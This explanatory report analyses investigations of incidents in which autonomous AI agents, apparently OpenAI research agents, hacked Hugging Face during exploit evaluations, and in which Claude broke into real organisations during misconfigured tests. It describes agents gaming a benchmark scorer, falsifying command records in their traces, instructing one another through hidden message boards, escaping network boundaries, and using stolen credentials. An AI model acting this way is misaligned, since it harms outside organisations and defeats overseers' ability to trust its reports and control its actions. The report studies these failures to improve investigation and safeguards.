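According to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*, Hugging Face closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected systems, replaced credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement. OpenAI stopped the running evaluations and then blocked ExploitGym. It disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July it had reportedly shut down all work with the research model's family and locked the weights. On 29 July it found another checkpoint from that family, which shows how hard it can be to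 pause every similar agent without a complete list of copies.

### Which causes each report names

| Report | Main evidence | Causes it names | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Recovered actions and its own logs | An attempt to cheat a test; weaknesses in its own servers | How OpenAI had trained the agents |
| OpenAI | Traces, reasoning text and training records | Impossible tasks, persistence, messages between agents, training that rewarded cheating, a shared credential, software flaws, missing safeguards | How much each cause contributed |
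| METR and Redwood | About 1,300 transcripts and 70,000 messages and files | Impossible tasks, agents able to communicate, many long runs launched together | Training, safeguards and OpenAI's response, all out of scope |

The reports differ on the agents' aim. In a timeline quoted in Schneier's (2026) *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face infers that the agent was trying to cheat because the platform might hold the test's solutions. OpenAI also describes a search for solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who had the agents' messages and reasoning text, concluded that the agents mainly wanted information about the automated scorer.

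Agents had already worked out a way to produce the required answers. But in their reasoning text, they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers, an idea they took from a paper about the benchmark. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI never ran such a check. If so, the agents attacked another company to learn how to fool a check that did not exist. Removing the solutions from Hugging Face would not have removed this motive.

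Investigators who see only actions can also misjudge the agents' reasoning. In July Fortune (2026) suggested that the models may not have considered their work cheating. It quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report and thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But the transcripts examined in August contained reasoning that the attack was outside the task and unethical.

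### The five questions applied to Hugging Face

The agents did make the calls, but their traces were not fully reliable. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents made the record show one command while they ran another. Wijk and colleagues found only small tests of this kind, but they can't rule out better-hidden cases, so Hugging Face's own logs are valuable.

OpenAI's instructions told agents to use only the specified weakness, so the operator's text did not direct the attack. But agents gave each other assignments. Of 30 agents sampled at random, 9 had received work that originated with a single coordinating agent. Agents have no authority to instruct each other, so these messages fit the definition of prompt injection even though no outside attacker wrote them. To measure their effect, OpenAI would have to replay the same tasks with and without the message board.

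Nobody has answered the third question. About 95% of the agents involved used the research model and about 5% used GPT-5.6 Sol. This doesn't show that the research model was more prone to attack, because it may also have powered most of the agents that OpenAI launched. Wijk and colleagues could not query the research model, and OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either. Locking the weights reduced the risk of another incident, but it also prevented replays that would have helped explain what happened.

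In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the system prompt and harness of its coding product, Codex, could cut the rate at which other models compromised outside systems to less than 1% of the baseline. This is good evidence that the prompt and harness matter, but OpenAI tested them together, so the results can't separate their effects. A hundredfold reduction also might not be enough at this scale, because it would still leave about 7 of 700 attacking agents, and a single agent had started the main message board.

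The agents used credentials they should not have had. They found Hugging Face users' tokens in public places and took others from inside the company. OpenAI had also given many research workloads the same credential for its software service. It removed this credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July, blocked the known weakness and rebuilt the service, which erased the first message board. By 8 July agents had reached the internet through a different flaw and started new boards. The later attack therefore didn't need the shared credential, though the credential may have contributed indirectly. OpenAI notes that the research model had been in training while the first board existed.

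The environment also contributed. The 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Time may explain part of this, since agents also joined more often when they had a larger reasoning budget. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible by the intended route, which is compatible with OpenAI's 22% if models solved some of those tasks by another route.

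OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among the contributing factors. OpenAI could test a simple fix by letting agents report a task as impossible and counting how often they still look for another way out.

Training is harder to test as a cause. OpenAI's review found that cheating and attempts to probe the environment became more common during training runs that contributed to the research model, and that this behaviour was sometimes rewarded. The trend fits training being a cause, but many other things change during training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes METR's preferred approach, which includes running the models involved, searching the training data and removing parts of it to see how the behaviour changes. METR says this could take weeks or months.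 Wijk and colleagues had six days on site and mostly relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read the transcripts.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

Anthropic disclosed its own three break-ins at the end of July and emphasised how the tests were set up. The answer to the fifth question is clearly "yes", because the environment had an unintended internet connection. The answer to the second is less simple, because the prompt asked for an attack on targets it wrongly described as simulated.

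OpenAI's agents acted against their instructions, whereas Claude had false information about where it was, so the two cases need different first fixes. A network block that engineers test from inside the environment would have protected the organisations Claude broke into. An accurate prompt would also have protected them if Claude had followed it. OpenAI already had a network boundary and clear instructions, but agents got through the boundary and disobeyed the instructions.

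Misconfiguration and the model can both contribute to an incident. Anthropic could replay the tests with the same false prompt but clearer signs that the targets were real, and compare how often different versions of the model stop. It could also replay them with an accurate prompt. If the model then stopped every time, the false prompt would account for most of the behaviour.

A faulty test setup can't explain every such incident, since Anthropic deliberately sent Claude to real web pages in the test that produced the false Philadelphia tip. The Decoder reports that METR had documented 44 cases, across several developers, in which agents acted against their users' intentions. The problem is therefore not confined to one company's tests, but the count doesn't give a rate because it leaves out the runs that went well.

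### One root cause or several?

Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* concludes that the incident was essentially "caused by a failure of safeguards". CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI considers it as much a failure of alignment (the models' behaviour) as of security. The commentator Dubach argues that the incident involved a whole agent system, including tools, permissions, network paths, monitoring and time.

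Naming one cause has practical advantages. A single finding can have one owner, one deadline and one test of whether the repair worked. With a list of eight causes, each team may expect another to act. Sometimes one repair would have been enough. OpenAI says its current monitoring of agents' reasoning text would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

That claim is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI made it after studying the incident and outsiders have not verified it. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and in June OpenAI's staff saw an alert and let the evaluation continue.

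Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, rejects the search for a single root cause. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she treats safety as a problem of control. An accident happens when a system as a whole fails to enforce the limits that keep it safe, and this can happen even if every component works as designed. In the leaked-address case, the model responded to a request, the database answered a query that carried a valid token and the email tool sent a message, all without malfunctioning.

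In her approach, investigators also ask why people's decisions seemed reasonable to them at the time. They would look beyond the on-call staff's decision to let the June evaluation continue and ask what the staff knew about the message board, whether they had authority to stop a run, and how a false alarm would have affected them. The answers could lead to a repair that also helps the next person on call.

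However, this approach has no natural stopping point. Every condition has another behind it, such as a budget, a deadline or a manager's preference, and few of these can be tested by replay. A long list can also make an important cause look no more important than a trivial one.

Leveson's position fits these incidents better than the other. OpenAI's repairs of 5 and 6 July addressed the causes it had found by then, but agents got out again within two days. The case for clear ownership is also sound, and a team can apply both positions. It can list every condition that changed the outcome in a test, keep untested conditions on a separate list, and give each repair an owner and a date. One person should be accountable for the whole list.

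When an incident needed two causes to happen, it makes sense to start with the repair that would prevent the most other incidents. In the address case, filtering out fake delivery notes would stop one trick, while a token with narrower permissions would also limit the damage from token theft, a differently worded email or an ordinary model error.

### Who gains from each explanation

| Where the blame falls | Who gains | What may go unrepaired |
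|---|---|---|
| The model | The company that uses it, which can demand a fix or compensation | Wide tokens and missing checks |
| The customer's prompt | The AI company, which need not change the model | A model that follows strangers' instructions too readily |
| The access settings | The AI company, and firms that sell security products | The behaviour that led the agent to misuse its access |
| The test environment | The developer, because its public products look unaffected | Behaviour that could also appear in normal use |

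OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack an "outlier scenario" and stresses that its products have safeguards that the tests lacked. It has a commercial reason to reassure customers. But it also reported that its own training had rewarded cheating and that its staff had let an evaluation continue after an alert. These admissions are more convincing than the reassurance because a company gains little from inventing them.

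Outside investigators have interests too. Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, estimated to cost about $400,000. They disclose that METR depends on good relations with AI companies and that not wanting to discourage future access affected their judgment while drafting, but they stand by their conclusions. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI limited their review to a short period. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* objected to OpenAI's "extremely restrictive terms". The commenter wanted access like that of US transport accident investigators and suggested that the law should require it after serious incidents.

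The kitchen shop can't order an investigation of that kind, but it can insist on testable claims. The shop can use its replay counts to support a claim that the model was at fault. If the AI company blames the shop's token, it should identify the recorded requests that a narrower token would have rejected.
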